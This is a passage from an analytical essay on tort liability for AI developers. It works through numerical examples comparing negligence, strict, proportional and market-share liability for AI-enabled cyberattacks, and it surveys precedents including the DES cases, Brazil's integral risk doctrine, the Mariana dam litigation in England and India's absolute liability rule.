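Weil replies that legislatures could influence developers sooner by enacting strict liability before the first big cases, since developers respond to what they expect to pay. Compulsory insurance could bring in insurers, who may judge the risk more cautiously. Regulators would have to estimate the same risks as juries, but before anything had gone wrong. Weil accepts that tort law misses some dangers. If a company publishes a model that helps rivals catch up, and the added pressure leads another developer to be careless, courts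 are unlikely to hold the first company liable.

The disagreement is smaller for precautions whose value is already clear. Strict liability isn't needed to discover that a hacking test should not be accidentally connected to the internet, and a regulator could require companies to check. Weil's argument is stronger where nobody yet knows what the rule should be.

### Would a tougher fault rule do just as well?

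Even without adopting strict liability, lawmakers could help victims who cannot see inside a developer's lab. They could order the company to disclose evidence or make it prove that it took care. The European Commission's draft directive on AI liability, which it has since withdrawn, would have kept the fault requirement and made fault easier to prove. Courts have handled difficult technical evidence before, including in a case about chainsaw safety. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide.

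These changes would make careless developers pay more often. But a developer that could show it had been careful would still pay nothing, so it would have no more reason than before to count the remaining harm when deciding whether to release a model. Legislatures could set the required care extremely high, but in the example a standard of 80 turned negligence into strict liability.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that strict product liability has also moved towards negligence in cases about design and warnings, because the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. The article still considers truly strict liability, like the rule for manufacturing defects, a workable option for AI. The best rule may also vary by product. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue favours liability without fault for some kinds of AI, but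 would mostly keep existing law, with a heightened duty of care, for financial and legal advice.

Critics also object to comparing AI to dynamite and wild animals. They say that AI may bring much wider benefits. They also say that experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas people agreed that dynamite and wild animals were dangerous because they had seen the damage. The 2026 break-ins weaken this objection for hacking, but not for harms that have yet to happen, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

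American courts usually apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, so the dispute would be about the danger. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because the basic model does not depend on how common an activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues nevertheless expect courts to be slow to extend strict liability to AI, and note that judges rarely apply this kind of strict liability to dangerous objects that are no longer in the maker's possession.

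Some also object that strict liability is unfair because no developer can guarantee how its model will behave, so even the most careful company would have to pay for accidents it could not have prevented. Under negligence, the victim pays for those accidents instead, despite having no say in whether to release the model.

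## What happens to incentives when proof of causation is dropped?

The comparison of fault and strict liability assumed that everyone knew who had caused the accident. Here we assume that nobody can tell. A developer's AI model might help someone carry out a cyberattack that does $1,000 million of damage, and hackers using no AI might carry out an identical attack. As before, the yearly chance of an attack through the developer's model is 10 percent if the developer spends nothing on care, 5 percent if it spends $20 million and 3 percent if it spends $60 million. The yearly chance of an attack without AI is a further 10 percent, whatever the developer does. For simplicity, we also assume that the two attacks never happen in the same year and that the developer is strictly liable.

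The other hackers cause $100 million of expected harm a year with or without the developer. The developer's project therefore still costs society $100 million, $70 million or $90 million, depending on how much it spends on care, and spending $20 million is still best. The table shows the developer's own yearly cost, including care and expected payments, under five rules for attacks of unknown origin.

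| Spending on care | Pays only if "more likely than not" the cause | Pays for every attack | Pays in proportion to its risk | Pays a fixed one-third share | Pays a flat levy of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 170 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 190 | 90 | 103.3 | 110 |

The developer chooses the lowest figure in each column. It spends 20 on care if it pays for every attack or in proportion to its risk, and nothing under the other three rules.

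### The ordinary standard of proof

If the developer spends nothing on care, its model accounts for half of the expected attacks. If it spends 20 on care, the share falls to a third, and if it spends 60, to 23 percent. The probability that its model caused a given attack never exceeds half, so no victim can win, and the developer has no reason to take care. It would also go ahead with a project worth only 10 to it, although the project costs society 100.

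The outcome depends on how active the other hackers are, which the developer does not control. If they add only 2 percent instead of 10, the developer is the likelier source at every level of care, so it pays for every attack, including theirs, and spends 20 on care. If they add 4 percent, the developer's share of the risk is 56 percent when it spends 20 and 43 percent when it spends 60. The lower share is below the threshold, so the developer would pay no damages. It therefore spends 60, and society wastes 20. The same standard of proof can lead to too little care, the right amount or too much.

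In *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, Shavell (1985) analysed cases where the cause of harm is uncertain, such as a lung cancer that might have come from medical x-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. He found that imposing liability only above a fixed probability of causation can distort behaviour, partly because firms that always fall below the threshold escape liability for harm they cause.

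Proof of causation can also fail when the victim knows which model was involved. Spending 20 on care halves the risk that a developer's model causes an attack. If a careless developer's model does cause one, there is a 50 percent chance that proper care would have prevented it, which falls short of "more likely than not". A court that required proof that care would have prevented the attack would reject every negligence claim, and the developer would again spend nothing on care.

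### Liability for every attack

Suppose instead that the court presumes causation and the developer has no evidence to rebut it. The developer then pays for every attack, including those by other hackers. It still spends 20 on care, because the 100 it pays for other hackers' attacks is the same however much it spends on care.

Shavell (1980), in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability*, reached this result in general form. The scope of liability is the set of circumstances in which an injurer can owe damages. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, explains that too wide a scope does not make a strictly liable firm too careful, because extra care does not reduce what it pays for harm it cannot prevent. Too narrow a scope does reduce care, because the firm ignores part of the harm that care would avert.

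The wide scope of liability distorts the firm's decision about whether to go ahead at all. A project worth 120 to the developer, with a true cost of 70, would leave society 50 better off. But the developer would have to pay 170, so it abandons the project. This makes nobody safer from the other hackers, who carry on as before. Shavell called such liability "crushing". Ben-Shahar gives the example of a car maker that makes fewer cars because it has to pay for accidents due to bad roads.

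The burden of the rule depends on how much of the harm would occur without AI. If a model raised a country's yearly fraud losses from 1,000 to 1,005, and its developer had to pay for every fraud of unknown origin, the developer would pay 1,005 for causing 5 of harm if none of the frauds could be traced. If only an AI agent could have carried out an intrusion, the developer would not be paying for harm from other sources, and the rule works like ordinary strict liability.

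Dropping the causal requirement does less harm under negligence. If due care costs 20, a developer that spends 20 owes nothing for any attack, whoever carried it out, while one that spends nothing faces 200 in damages. The developer therefore spends 20 and goes ahead with the project worth 120. This result depends on two conditions. First, courts must set due care by looking only at the harm that care can prevent. In Ben-Shahar's example, a flood too severe for proper defences to hold back should have no bearing on how strong the defences ought to be. Second, courts must judge correctly whether a developer took due care. If they wrongly find a careful developer careless one time in five, its expected damages are 30 a year, compared with 10 when it pays only for its own attacks. The second condition is doubtful because courts have so little experience of judging care in AI development.

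Some economists have gone further and denied that causation matters as a separate question. Ronald Coase treated an injury as the result of two conflicting activities, each as necessary to the harm as the other. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Landes and Posner (1983) concluded that an economic analysis of torts can mostly do without the concept of causation, and that the cause of an accident is whoever could have avoided it more cheaply. In the example, the developer can avert 50 of its own harm for 20, so it counts as the cause of that harm. It normally has no cheap way to stop the other hackers, so it does not count as the cause of the harm they do. Causation is still part of this analysis, because comparing the costs of avoiding harm requires knowing which harms each party could prevent.

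Sometimes, though, a developer can cheaply prevent harm that others would do. Suppose that spending 10 on finding and fixing flaws in banks' software would cut the other hackers' chance of success from 10 percent to 8, averting 20 of harm. A developer liable for every attack would spend the 10, but one liable only for the attacks it caused would not. This is probably the best economic argument for very broad liability, but a government could instead pay for the same work, without making the developer liable for 100 of harm from other people's attacks.

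### Liability in proportion to risk

Under proportional liability, the developer pays for a share of the harm from every attack, and that share equals the probability that its model was the source. If it spends 20 on care, the probability is one-third. Expected harm from all attacks is then 150, so the developer expects to pay 50, which equals the expected harm from its own model. With no care it would pay half of 200, and with 60 of care it would pay three-thirteenths of 130. Including the cost of care, its total costs are 100 with no care, 70 with 20 of care and 90 with 60, the same as society's. It therefore spends 20, carries out the project worth 120 and drops one worth 50.

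In his 1985 paper, Shavell identified proportional liability as the remedy for the threshold's distortions. A year earlier, the law professor David Rosenberg had argued in the Harvard Law Review for using it in mass exposure cases, in which a substance raises the rate of disease across a population.

The rule can work even when no one knows who caused the harm, because incentives affect behavior before the accident. Economists distinguish retrospective causation, the ordinary but-for test, from prospective causation, which asks only whether an act made the harm more likely. Ben-Shahar gives the example of an 1899 case in which a speeding streetcar reached a certain spot just as a tree fell there. The speeding was a retrospective cause, since a slower car would not have been there at that moment, but it was not a prospective cause, since speeding did not make the car more likely to be hit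 by a tree. A penalty for speeding would therefore prevent no such accidents. Only prospective causation matters for deterrence, and a probability is enough to measure it.

Some American courts already use a proportional rule in medical cases, called "loss of chance". Suppose a doctor's mistake cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40 percent to 10 percent, and the patient dies. The family cannot show that the mistake probably caused the death, because the patient would probably have died anyway. A Massachusetts jury would award 30 percent of full damages, matching the 30-point drop in the chance of survival. That is slightly too little, because the mistake causes a third of the deaths: of 100 such patients, 90 die, and 60 would have died with proper treatment. Since the doctor pays 30 percent of full damages in only 90 of the 100 cases, the expected payment per patient is 27 percent of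 full damages, while the expected harm is 30 percent.

Proportional liability suits harm that came from one source or another, but not harm that required both. Suppose an attack succeeds only if a model writes working attack code and a hospital has failed to update its software. Either the developer or the hospital could have prevented the whole loss. If a court divides the loss equally between them, each bears only half of the harm that its own precautions would prevent, so each may take too few. Attacks that use AI will often be of this kind, because the model, the company that deployed it and the victim's own security can all contribute.

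### Shares of the market

The one-third share in the table was chosen to be accurate for a careful developer. If the developer spends 20 on care, its model causes a third of the expected attacks, and a fixed one-third share makes it pay 50, which equals the harm its model causes. But the share stays at one-third if the developer stops taking care. It then saves 20, while its expected payments rise by only 16.7, because others pay for two-thirds of the extra harm.

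The other attacks could equally come through two rival developers of the same size, each spending 20 on care. All three then have the same reason to stop spending it. Once they have all stopped, expected harm is 300 and each pays 100. None of them gains by starting again alone, since its total cost would rise to 103.3. If they could hold one another to spending 20 on care, each would have a total cost of only 70. A market-share rule therefore gives the firms in an industry a reason to adopt safety standards together, though none has a reason to take that care alone. The blasting cap makers in *Hall* already had a trade association that could have enforced such standards. It is much less certain that rival AI developers could enforce them on one another.

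A developer with more than 40 percent of the market would take the precaution on its own, because it would save more in damages than the 20 it spent on care. Frontier AI has so few firms that one could reach that share in a particular market. Smaller firms would still take precautions that are cheap enough. A firm with a tenth of the market has reason to take any precaution that prevents harm worth more than ten times its cost.

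Because DES pills were identical, sales were a much better guide to risk. A company that sold half as many pills did about half as much harm and paid about half as much, so the rule gave it the right incentive to limit its sales or leave the market. The Supreme Court of California also expected liability to encourage product safety, reasoning that manufacturers are in the best position to discover defects. Market-share liability gives only a weak incentive for this, since a company that made its pills safer than its rivals' would have kept only a fraction of the benefit. This would matter more for AI models, which are not interchangeable.

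Other courts adopted the idea with changes, while Missouri and Iowa refused to relax causation for DES at all. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals reviewed nearly a decade of experience in other states before choosing its own rule.

| State | How courts set each maker's share | Can a maker escape by proving that the pills were not its own? |
|---|---|---|
| California | By its share of sales | Yes |
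| Wisconsin | By the risk it created for this victim, with sales as one factor | Yes |
| Washington | Equally, unless a maker proves that its share of sales was smaller | Yes |
| New York | By its share of national sales | No, if it sold DES for use in pregnancy |

Wisconsin's rule is the closest to proportional liability, because a jury can consider what each company actually did. The New York court called it the most refined approach but feared the consequences of making an open-ended assessment of scores of companies in every case. Nearly 500 similar lawsuits were already pending in New York, and a new law reviving old claims was expected to add more. Even California's simpler test had led to years of litigation over market shares, until the parties agreed to use the national market.

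The New York judges gave up the claim that each company's payments would match the harm it did in the state. They instead based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large, so they would not excuse a company that could prove it had not made a particular victim's pills. They reasoned that escaping liability because its pills had a memorable shape would be a windfall for a company.

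Market-share liability can make a firm whose products are easy to trace pay for more harm than it caused. Suppose 100 women each suffer $1 million of harm, and one company, with 30 percent of sales, made the pills that harmed 30 of them. Its pills are so distinctive that those 30 can identify them and the other 70 can rule them out. In New York the company would owe full damages to the 30 under ordinary product liability, plus 30 percent of the other 70 women's losses. It would pay $51 million for $30 million of harm. In California it would pay only the $30 million, because it could avoid liability to the other 70 by proving it didn't make their pills. Those women would then recover only 70 percent of their losses, because the company's rivals would still owe only their combined market share.

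An AI developer can choose to make its product more traceable by keeping detailed logs or adding hidden marks to its model's output. Under New York's rule, it would pay more if it did. Under California's rule, a developer safer than its rivals would have good reason to be traceable, since it could then prove that it did not cause most of the harm. A more dangerous developer would prefer to remain untraceable and pay only its market share.

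### What the payment has to depend on

The five results follow from one calculation. Let T(x) be the amount a developer expects to pay when it spends x on care. It chooses x to minimise x + T(x). Society's cost is still x + p(x)H, counting only attacks through the developer's model. If T(x) equals p(x)H plus any fixed amount, the developer takes the right amount of care, because the fixed amount doesn't affect the choice. If the fixed amount is zero, it also takes on the right projects.

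Let q be the chance of an attack by others. When the developer pays for every attack, T(x) is p(x)H + qH, and the fixed amount, qH, is 100. Under proportional liability, the fixed amount is zero. If the developer pays a fixed share s, T(x) is s(p(x) + q)H, so it receives only the fraction s of the benefit of its own care. With a flat levy, T(x) does not change with x. A levy of 50 could pay victims generously, but the developer would take no care, and a project worth 80 would go ahead while costing society 100. A risk-rated levy, which varies with the payer's own risk, would restore the incentive to the extent that the rate follows the developer's care.

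So the incentive to take care depends on how much the payment varies with the firm's own risk. Proof of causation is one way to create that variation, but not the only one. In the example, the ordinary standard of proof produces no care because victims can never prove causation, while liability for every attack produces the right care without proof of the source.

Negligence is a slight exception to this lesson, because the threat of full damages is enough to make the developer careful even though its payment no longer varies with risk once it takes due care.

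The lesson also assumes that the firm that pays chooses the level of care and cannot pass the cost on. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model provider and the firms that build on its model bargain over access fees and safety spending. Making the provider liable directly raises investment in safety but indirectly lowers it, and the nature of the costs determines which effect is larger. In one case, investment and profits do not change, and the provider charges higher fees.

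### Can courts measure the risk?

The most practical objection to proportional liability is that a court would have to estimate how likely an attack was through the developer's model and how likely it was from all other sources, and nobody knows these probabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially because full information about companies' risk management is not public.

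Courts can preserve the incentive to take care without estimating the developer's share precisely. In the example, the developer still spends 20 on care if courts consistently misstate its share by the same factor, as long as that factor is between 0.4 and 2. Errors of that size would distort the choice of projects, but not the level of care. Using a figure that ignores what the developer did, such as an industry average, is much worse. Even if the average is accurate for the industry, each developer's payment no longer falls by the full amount when it becomes safer, so the result is the same as with a fixed share. A rough estimate that reflects the developer's tests, safeguards and monitoring would be better than a precise one based on sales.

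A court can respond only to the evidence that survives. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI that acts as a doctor. If the medical record can separate the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from the patient's failure to follow advice, making the AI's side pay for its errors works as the standard theory predicts. If the record is too coarse for that, there may be no rule that achieves the best outcome, because payments large enough to discipline the AI would also insure patients against the results of ignoring advice. Chan finds that when several causes combine, courts should score each party's marginal responsibility, which is roughly how much a change in its conduct would have changed the outcome, rather than ask which cause was the most probable.

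*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating such scores for AI agents by working out how much each component of a system contributed to a harm and then matching components to the companies behind them. Each company receives a score between 0 and 1 on several dimensions of responsibility, and weights reflect how important each dimension is. Good records could make the measurement of each component's contribution more objective, but somebody has to choose the weights, so two courts with the same logs could reach different shares.

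*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a chain in which one company supplies training data, a second trains a model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it and a user does harm. It would divide liability by how much each party's intent, at its own stage, shaped the harmful output. A developer would owe less if a later company removed the model's safeguards. That is sensible if the safeguards would have worked. But a developer that means no harm and skips its tests may add more danger than one with a questionable purpose and excellent controls. Dividing liability by intent would therefore encourage care only if courts treated neglected precautions as part of intent.

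In an American trial, jurors may decide how to divide responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that people assigned more causal responsibility to an AI when it chose the means to a human's goal, or chose both the goal and the means, than when it had less freedom. An AI cannot pay damages, so it matters what jurors do with its share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a mock-jury study, roughly a third of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario, and some of that blame shifted to the victim or the AI's user. Any such shift reduces what the developer pays, for reasons unrelated to its precautions. These are shares of fault, not probabilities of causation, so they give only indirect evidence of how jurors would handle a proportional rule.

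### Paying for what others did

The dissenters in *Sindell* mainly objected that companies would pay for harm they had probably not caused. They also argued that the burden would fall unevenly on companies that could be sued in California, and that DES victims would be better off than ordinary accident victims, who depend on the one person who hurt them for compensation. California later partly addressed these objections by limiting each company's liability to its own market share, even when other makers were missing from the lawsuit.

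The main objection, that developers pay for harm they didn't cause, applies more to some rules than to others. A developer that is liable for every attack pays for harm caused by others, which comes to 100 a year in the example. Under market shares, a careful firm subsidises careless ones. If one of three equal developers spends 20 on care and the other two spend nothing, each expects to pay 83.3 in damages, although the careful one causes only 50 of harm and the others cause 100 each. Proportional liability avoids both problems on average. In a single case, a developer may still pay a victim it didn't harm, but it also pays less than full damages to the victims it did harm.

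That defence works only when there are many cases. The DES makers faced hundreds of plaintiffs, so overpayments and underpayments had room to cancel out. A $1,000 million cyberattack might happen once. A developer that pays a third of the bill pays $333 million too much if it did not cause the attack and $667 million too little if it did, and there may be no later cases to offset the error. The developer still has an incentive to take precautions, because that depends on what it expected to pay when it chose them, but it is no longer true that each company ends up paying for its own harm.

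*Probabilistic Causation in Efficiency-Based Liability Judgments* argues that economic theories cannot coherently explain why tort law requires causation, so efficiency cannot be what tort law is fundamentally about. This may well be right about the law judges apply, and it gives a legislature that cares about more than deterrence a reason to hesitate before dropping the requirement.

The dissenters also warned that such broad liability would discourage companies from bringing new drugs to market. In the example, the developer abandons the project worth 120 if it has to pay for every attack. Under proportional liability, the developer goes ahead with it, because that rule stops only projects whose own costs exceed their value to the developer.

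## Does Brazil's integral risk doctrine really do without causation?

Brazilian courts that apply integral risk, sometimes translated as "full risk", still require the victim to connect the harm to the polluting activity, but they don't let the polluter avoid liability by blaming a storm or a third party. Several Brazilian writers define the doctrine more broadly, as a duty to pay even when no causal link connects the defendant to the harm. If courts applied that definition, a firm could owe damages for accidents it had nothing to do with. For example, a developer could have to pay for every hacker's attack.

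### A storm is no excuse

The doctrine rests on Brazil's National Environmental Policy Law, Law 6.938 of 1981. Article 14, paragraph 1 requires polluters to repair the damage their activity causes to the environment and to other people, regardless of fault. Article 3 defines a polluter as anyone "directly or indirectly" responsible for the activity. Article 225, paragraph 3 of the 1988 Constitution also requires those who harm the environment to repair the damage, as well as face criminal and administrative penalties. These provisions do not mention integral risk or specify whether a polluter is liable if a landslide breaks a pipeline, so judges and scholars had to work that out.

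Silva and Reinig (2021), in *A responsabilidade civil ambiental por derramamento de óleo*, describe two readings. A minority of scholars favour the "created risk" theory, under which a business that creates a danger is liable without proof of fault unless it proves that a natural event broke the causal link. The majority favour integral risk, which removes this defence and the defence that a third party caused the damage.

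The English High Court's judgment on a Brazilian dam collapse, *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2025), collects the main Brazilian rulings. In 2012 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court on federal statutes, held the oil company Petrobras liable for a spill from a pipeline that a landslide had broken after torrential rain. In another case that year, Petrobras had to compensate a fisherman after a subsidiary's ship leaked naphtha into a port, even though it blamed a third party for moving a signal buoy. In 2014 the court made a landowner pay a trespasser who was burned by toxic waste on the land. Under the created risk theory, each defendant could have argued that someone or something else was to blame.

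Removing these defences can improve incentives. Suppose a mine's dam has a 1 percent chance each year of bursting in an exceptional storm and doing $1,000 million of damage. A larger spillway would cost $4 million a year and halve the risk, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. If the company can use the storm as a defence, liability gives it no reason to build the spillway, but without that defence the spillway would save it more in expected damages than it costs. A negligence rule would also work, but only if the court knew enough to find the company careless for not building the spillway. Similarly, if a criminal's free choice always excused an AI developer, filters that would stop some criminals would save the developer nothing in damages.

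If the victim has to show that the dam contributed to the harm, the integral risk doctrine does not impose the "crushing" liability that Shavell described. A company is liable when its dam bursts in a storm, but not when the same storm floods a valley with no dam.

### Do aircraft and car insurance belong on the list?

Brazilian textbooks often place nuclear damage, attacks on aircraft and compulsory vehicle insurance under integral risk as well. Only nuclear damage fits well, and the courts have barely tested it. A 1977 statute made nuclear operators liable without fault but allowed some exemptions. The 1988 Constitution then made liability independent of fault without mentioning exemptions. Silvestre and Mill (2020), in *The Causal Link in Integral Risk Theory*, accept the argument that the Constitution thereby adopted integral risk, but they found no Brazilian ruling that applied the doctrine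 to a nuclear accident. After the radiological accident in Goiânia, the Superior Court of Justice presumed causation rather than dispensing with it when it considered pensions for police officers and firefighters who had been in contact with the material.

The aircraft rule is closer to state insurance. Law 10.744 of 2003 allows the federal government to cover damage from terrorist attacks and acts of war against Brazilian airliners, up to the equivalent of $1 billion. The government pays for attacks it did not commit, but the victim's loss must still result from the attack. Compulsory vehicle insurance, under a 1974 law, paid fixed sums on simple proof of an accident and the resulting injury, even if nobody could identify the vehicle. Drivers financed it through premiums, which Brazil stopped collecting in 2021. As with any insurance, the payer under either scheme need not have caused the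 harm, but the insured event must have.

Silvestre and Mill discuss a case about the 2014 World Cup in which Brazil's Supreme Federal Court made a similar distinction. A statute had made the federal government liable for damage connected with the tournament, and the challengers argued that this was integral risk. The court treated the government's liability as a kind of insurance for FIFA, football's governing body. It noted that the statute excluded harm for which FIFA or the victim was to blame, which an integral risk rule would not have done.

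Some lower courts have stretched the label much further. *RC Integral ou Teoria do Risco Integral*, an unsigned compilation of definitions and rulings, describes a case in which a court in Amazonas invoked integral risk to make a bank pay over an attempted robbery at a branch inside a municipal office. A labour court in Rio de Janeiro applied it to a workplace accident. In a third case, over unauthorised deductions from a pension, the court also said the company had been careless, so it hardly needed the doctrine. The compilation questions whether such broad use is constitutional, and notes that insurers have to define in advance the risks they cover. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 did not extend integral risk to AI and left harm from AI to the existing civil and consumer codes.

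### Dispensable, loosened or reread?

Scholars disagree about how much of the causation requirement remains under integral risk, and some consider it dispensable. Cristiano Chaves de Farias, Felipe Braga Netto and Nelson Rosenvald argued in 2015 that taking integral risk seriously means giving up the causal link. Other textbook writers define the doctrine as a duty to pay on proof of damage alone.

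A second group would still require causation but make it easier to prove. Antônio Herman Benjamin, a scholar who became president of the Superior Court of Justice, has argued that pollution often has so many sources that causation is extremely difficult or impossible to prove. Fábio Lucarelli went further and proposed that courts presume causation whenever the defendant's activity could have caused the harm. For an AI developer, this presumption would be the most far-reaching version of the doctrine, because almost any capable model could have written a given scam email. The developer might pay for frauds committed with rival models or with no AI at all. Other scholars reject such "probabilistic" causation.

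Silvestre and Mill conclude that the courts have reinterpreted the causal link rather than removed or simply loosened it. Brazil's ordinary civil law requires something close to a direct or typical cause. They illustrate the typical-cause test with a German case in which a man lost his leg in a car accident and later died in the war because he could not flee fast enough. His widow sued the person responsible for the accident and lost, because although the amputation was a condition of his death, accidents of that kind do not ordinarily lead to death in war.

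Integral risk drops the requirement that the harm be a typical result of the activity. Silvestre and Mill give the example of an oil tanker that sinks in a violent storm. Few voyages end in a spill, so a court looking for a typical cause might excuse the owner. Under integral risk, it is enough that the spill would not have happened if the oil had not been at sea. On its own, this test would make a truncheon manufacturer liable for every beating with its truncheons. Silvestre and Mill therefore also require the harm to fall within the purpose of the law, and they direct liability to whoever runs the risky activity. They point out that if no causal link were required, a mining company could have to pay for the collapse of another company's distant dam.

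This account fits the rulings better than the textbook definitions. The writers who call causation dispensable seem to be generalising from the defences that the courts reject. A 2020 ruling shows how the confusion arises. There was no doubt that a company had cleared protected forest to build a petrol station, but it blamed the authorities for granting the licence by mistake. Justice Nancy Andrighi quoted the view that causation is dispensable, but still found a causal link in the operation of the station.

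### The flooded house and the exploded tanker

The Superior Court of Justice confirmed the bar on defences in its 2014 Cataguases ruling, known as theme 707. The case was a "repetitive" appeal, a procedure in which the court settles a question for many similar lawsuits at once. A dam holding bauxite waste had failed and released two billion litres, which helped a river overflow and flood a woman's house. The mining company argued that heavy rain had caused the flood. The court would not consider the rain as an excuse, but it relied on a finding that the leak had contributed to the flood and that the water in her house contained the mineral. It also described the causal link as the factor that binds the risk to the harmful act, so it seems to have still required causation.

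The lack of a causal link decided the Vicuña case of 2017 (theme 957). On 15 November 2004 the Chilean tanker *Vicuña* exploded while unloading methanol at the port of Paranaguá. Four crew members died, fuel oil polluted the surrounding bays, and the authorities banned fishing for about two months. Hundreds of claims followed, two of which became test cases. In one of these, a fisherwoman sued only the three companies that had bought the methanol, not the shipowner, the seller or the port terminal. Two chambers of the state court had reached opposite conclusions about the buyers' liability.

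The Superior Court of Justice ruled unanimously for the buyers. It held that under integral risk, claimants must still prove a causal link between their losses and what the defendant did or failed to do. According to expert evidence, the fishing ban resulted from the ship's fuel oil, not the methanol. The dangers of shipping were part of the shipowner's and the terminal's businesses, and the seller had arranged the transport. The court added that the buyers could have been liable if they had neglected a duty, if the danger had been inherent in their business, or if they had been responsible for arranging the transport.

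Silva and Reinig argue that the judges were really deciding which business should bear the risk of a shipping accident, and that they put the answer in causal language. The but-for test handles the facts badly. The largest buyer had ordered about half of the 11,000 tonnes, so the voyage would probably have gone ahead if any one of the three had not bought, and no single purchase would count as a cause. But if causation extends to everyone whose custom made the voyage worthwhile, it also reaches the buyers' own customers, and so on without end. A court would face the same choice if an AI agent hacked a company while working for three clients. If it called the clients' orders too remote a cause, it would really be deciding that the risk belonged to the firm that built or ran the agent.

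One judge, Luis Felipe Salomão, wanted to apply the typical-cause test to environmental harm in general. Vasconcellos Júnior and Costa (2021), in *Os desafios de se estabelecer uma teoria adequada ao nexo causal*, accept the outcome for the buyers but call his reasoning a step backwards, since pollution victims rarely have expert evidence as clear as the report on the fuel oil. They overstate the test's standing by treating it as the court's general rule, because none of the other nine judges adopted it and a 2019 ruling rejected the civil code's version of it for environmental damage.

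Brazilian law is strictest on defendants when several parties have polluted the same place. In a 2009 case about a conservation area, Benjamin wrote that a defendant cannot escape liability because there were many other polluters and nobody can tell whose act finally caused the damage. Each polluter is liable for the whole loss and must then recover from the others. Benjamin also listed reversing the burden of proof among the ways to help victims of environmental harm.

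The burden of proving causation would matter more for AI than the bar on excuses. If a thief uses a chatbot to rob a shop, integral risk would stop the developer from blaming the thief. The shop would still need to show that the chatbot contributed to the theft, unless the court also reversed the burden of proof. In that case, the developer might have to pay in full because it could not prove that the thief would have succeeded without the chatbot.

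### The Mariana dam in an English court

The fullest test of the doctrine came in an English court. On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam near Mariana collapsed, killing 19 people and releasing more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste, which polluted the River Doce along more than 600 kilometres to the sea. The dam belonged to Samarco, a joint venture owned half by the Brazilian mining company Vale and half by a Brazilian subsidiary of BHP. More than 600,000 claimants sued two BHP parent companies in England.

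Mrs Justice O'Farrell had to determine Brazilian law from the evidence of Brazilian law professors. Both sides' experts agreed that liability requires a factual causal link between the activity and the damage, but they disagreed about how strong that link must be. BHP's expert argued that the defendant's conduct must be the direct and immediate cause. O'Farrell preferred the but-for test and held that a contributory cause is enough.

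She also accepted the claimants' expert's account of a second, looser link between the defendant and the activity. A company need not run the dam itself. Courts look at whether it controlled, took part in, financed or profited from the activity, although merely holding shares is not enough. This approach goes back to a 2007 ruling in which Benjamin treated those who let harm happen, finance it or benefit from it the same as those who cause it. Separating the two links resolves much of the scholarly dispute. The claimants had to show that the dam's waste had harmed them, but not that BHP's own conduct was the direct cause of the collapse.

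If a legislature copied this rule for AI, a developer's controlling shareholder might be liable for the model's harm, and so might a cloud company that financed the training and shared the profits. Both would have a reason to ask about safety before providing money. But a financier with no say over safety testing could do little except charge more or withdraw.

On 14 November 2025 O'Farrell held BHP liable both as a polluter and for fault, leaving the claimants' individual losses for later. Her reading of Brazilian law does not bind Brazilian courts, and practitioners still disagree with it. Sá and Aragão (2025), in *Environmental Law 2025*, a guide for lawyers, write, contrary to her ruling, that claimants must prove a direct and immediate link and that an indirect polluter is liable only for breaching a specific safety duty.

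### India's absolute liability

India has a similar rule. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum gas escaped from a factory in Delhi. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987), the Supreme Court of India held that a company running a hazardous industry is absolutely liable to everyone harmed by an accident in its operations. The older English rule, which made people strictly liable when dangerous things escaped from their land, had exceptions for natural events and the acts of strangers. The court refused to apply those exceptions. As in Brazil, the harm must still result from the accident. The court did not award compensation and left the leak's victims to bring their own claims.

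The Indian court went further than Brazil on the amount, saying that compensation should grow with the company's size and prosperity to deter harm. In the economic model this is a mistake unless many victims never sue, because the correct payment equals the harm, whoever caused it. A rich company would pay too much and cut back useful work, while a small one running the same risk would pay too little. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would face larger awards than a much smaller rival whose model did the same harm.

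Announcing a strict rule did not guarantee that companies would pay accordingly. In 1989 the same court approved a $470 million settlement for Bhopal without a trial on liability, and critics considered the amount far too small.

### Did it make anyone safer?

Supporters say that integral risk prevents harm as well as compensating for it, but the Brazilian debate is mostly about legal reasoning. In *O Risco e a Responsabilidade Ambiental no Superior Tribunal de Justiça*, Seixas (2020) studied how judges used the doctrine over two decades of rulings, not whether polluters became more careful. Seixas argues that it remains unsettled which test of causation applies and whether the doctrine covers every kind of environmental harm. This uncertainty makes it harder for companies to predict what they will owe, so their incentive to prevent harm is less precise.

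The doctrine's effect would be difficult to measure. The 1981 law covers the whole country, so no state can serve as a comparison, and the courts adopted integral risk gradually while mining and its regulation were also changing.

The Mariana collapse shows that broad liability is not enough to prevent a disaster. The dam had serious problems from the start, with large leaks in 2009 and structural defects that engineers found in its concrete drainage channels in 2010. Samarco's board nevertheless approved a plan in April 2011 to raise production of iron ore pellets by 38.6 percent, which meant more waste to store. In 2012 the company moved part of the dam's crest back with only a preliminary sketch as a design, and it kept building upwards after seepage and cracks appeared there in 2013. O'Farrell found that a proper stability analysis would have exposed the danger and that the collapse could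 have been prevented. All these decisions came decades after the 1981 law, though the Cataguases ruling on mining dams came only 14 months before the collapse.

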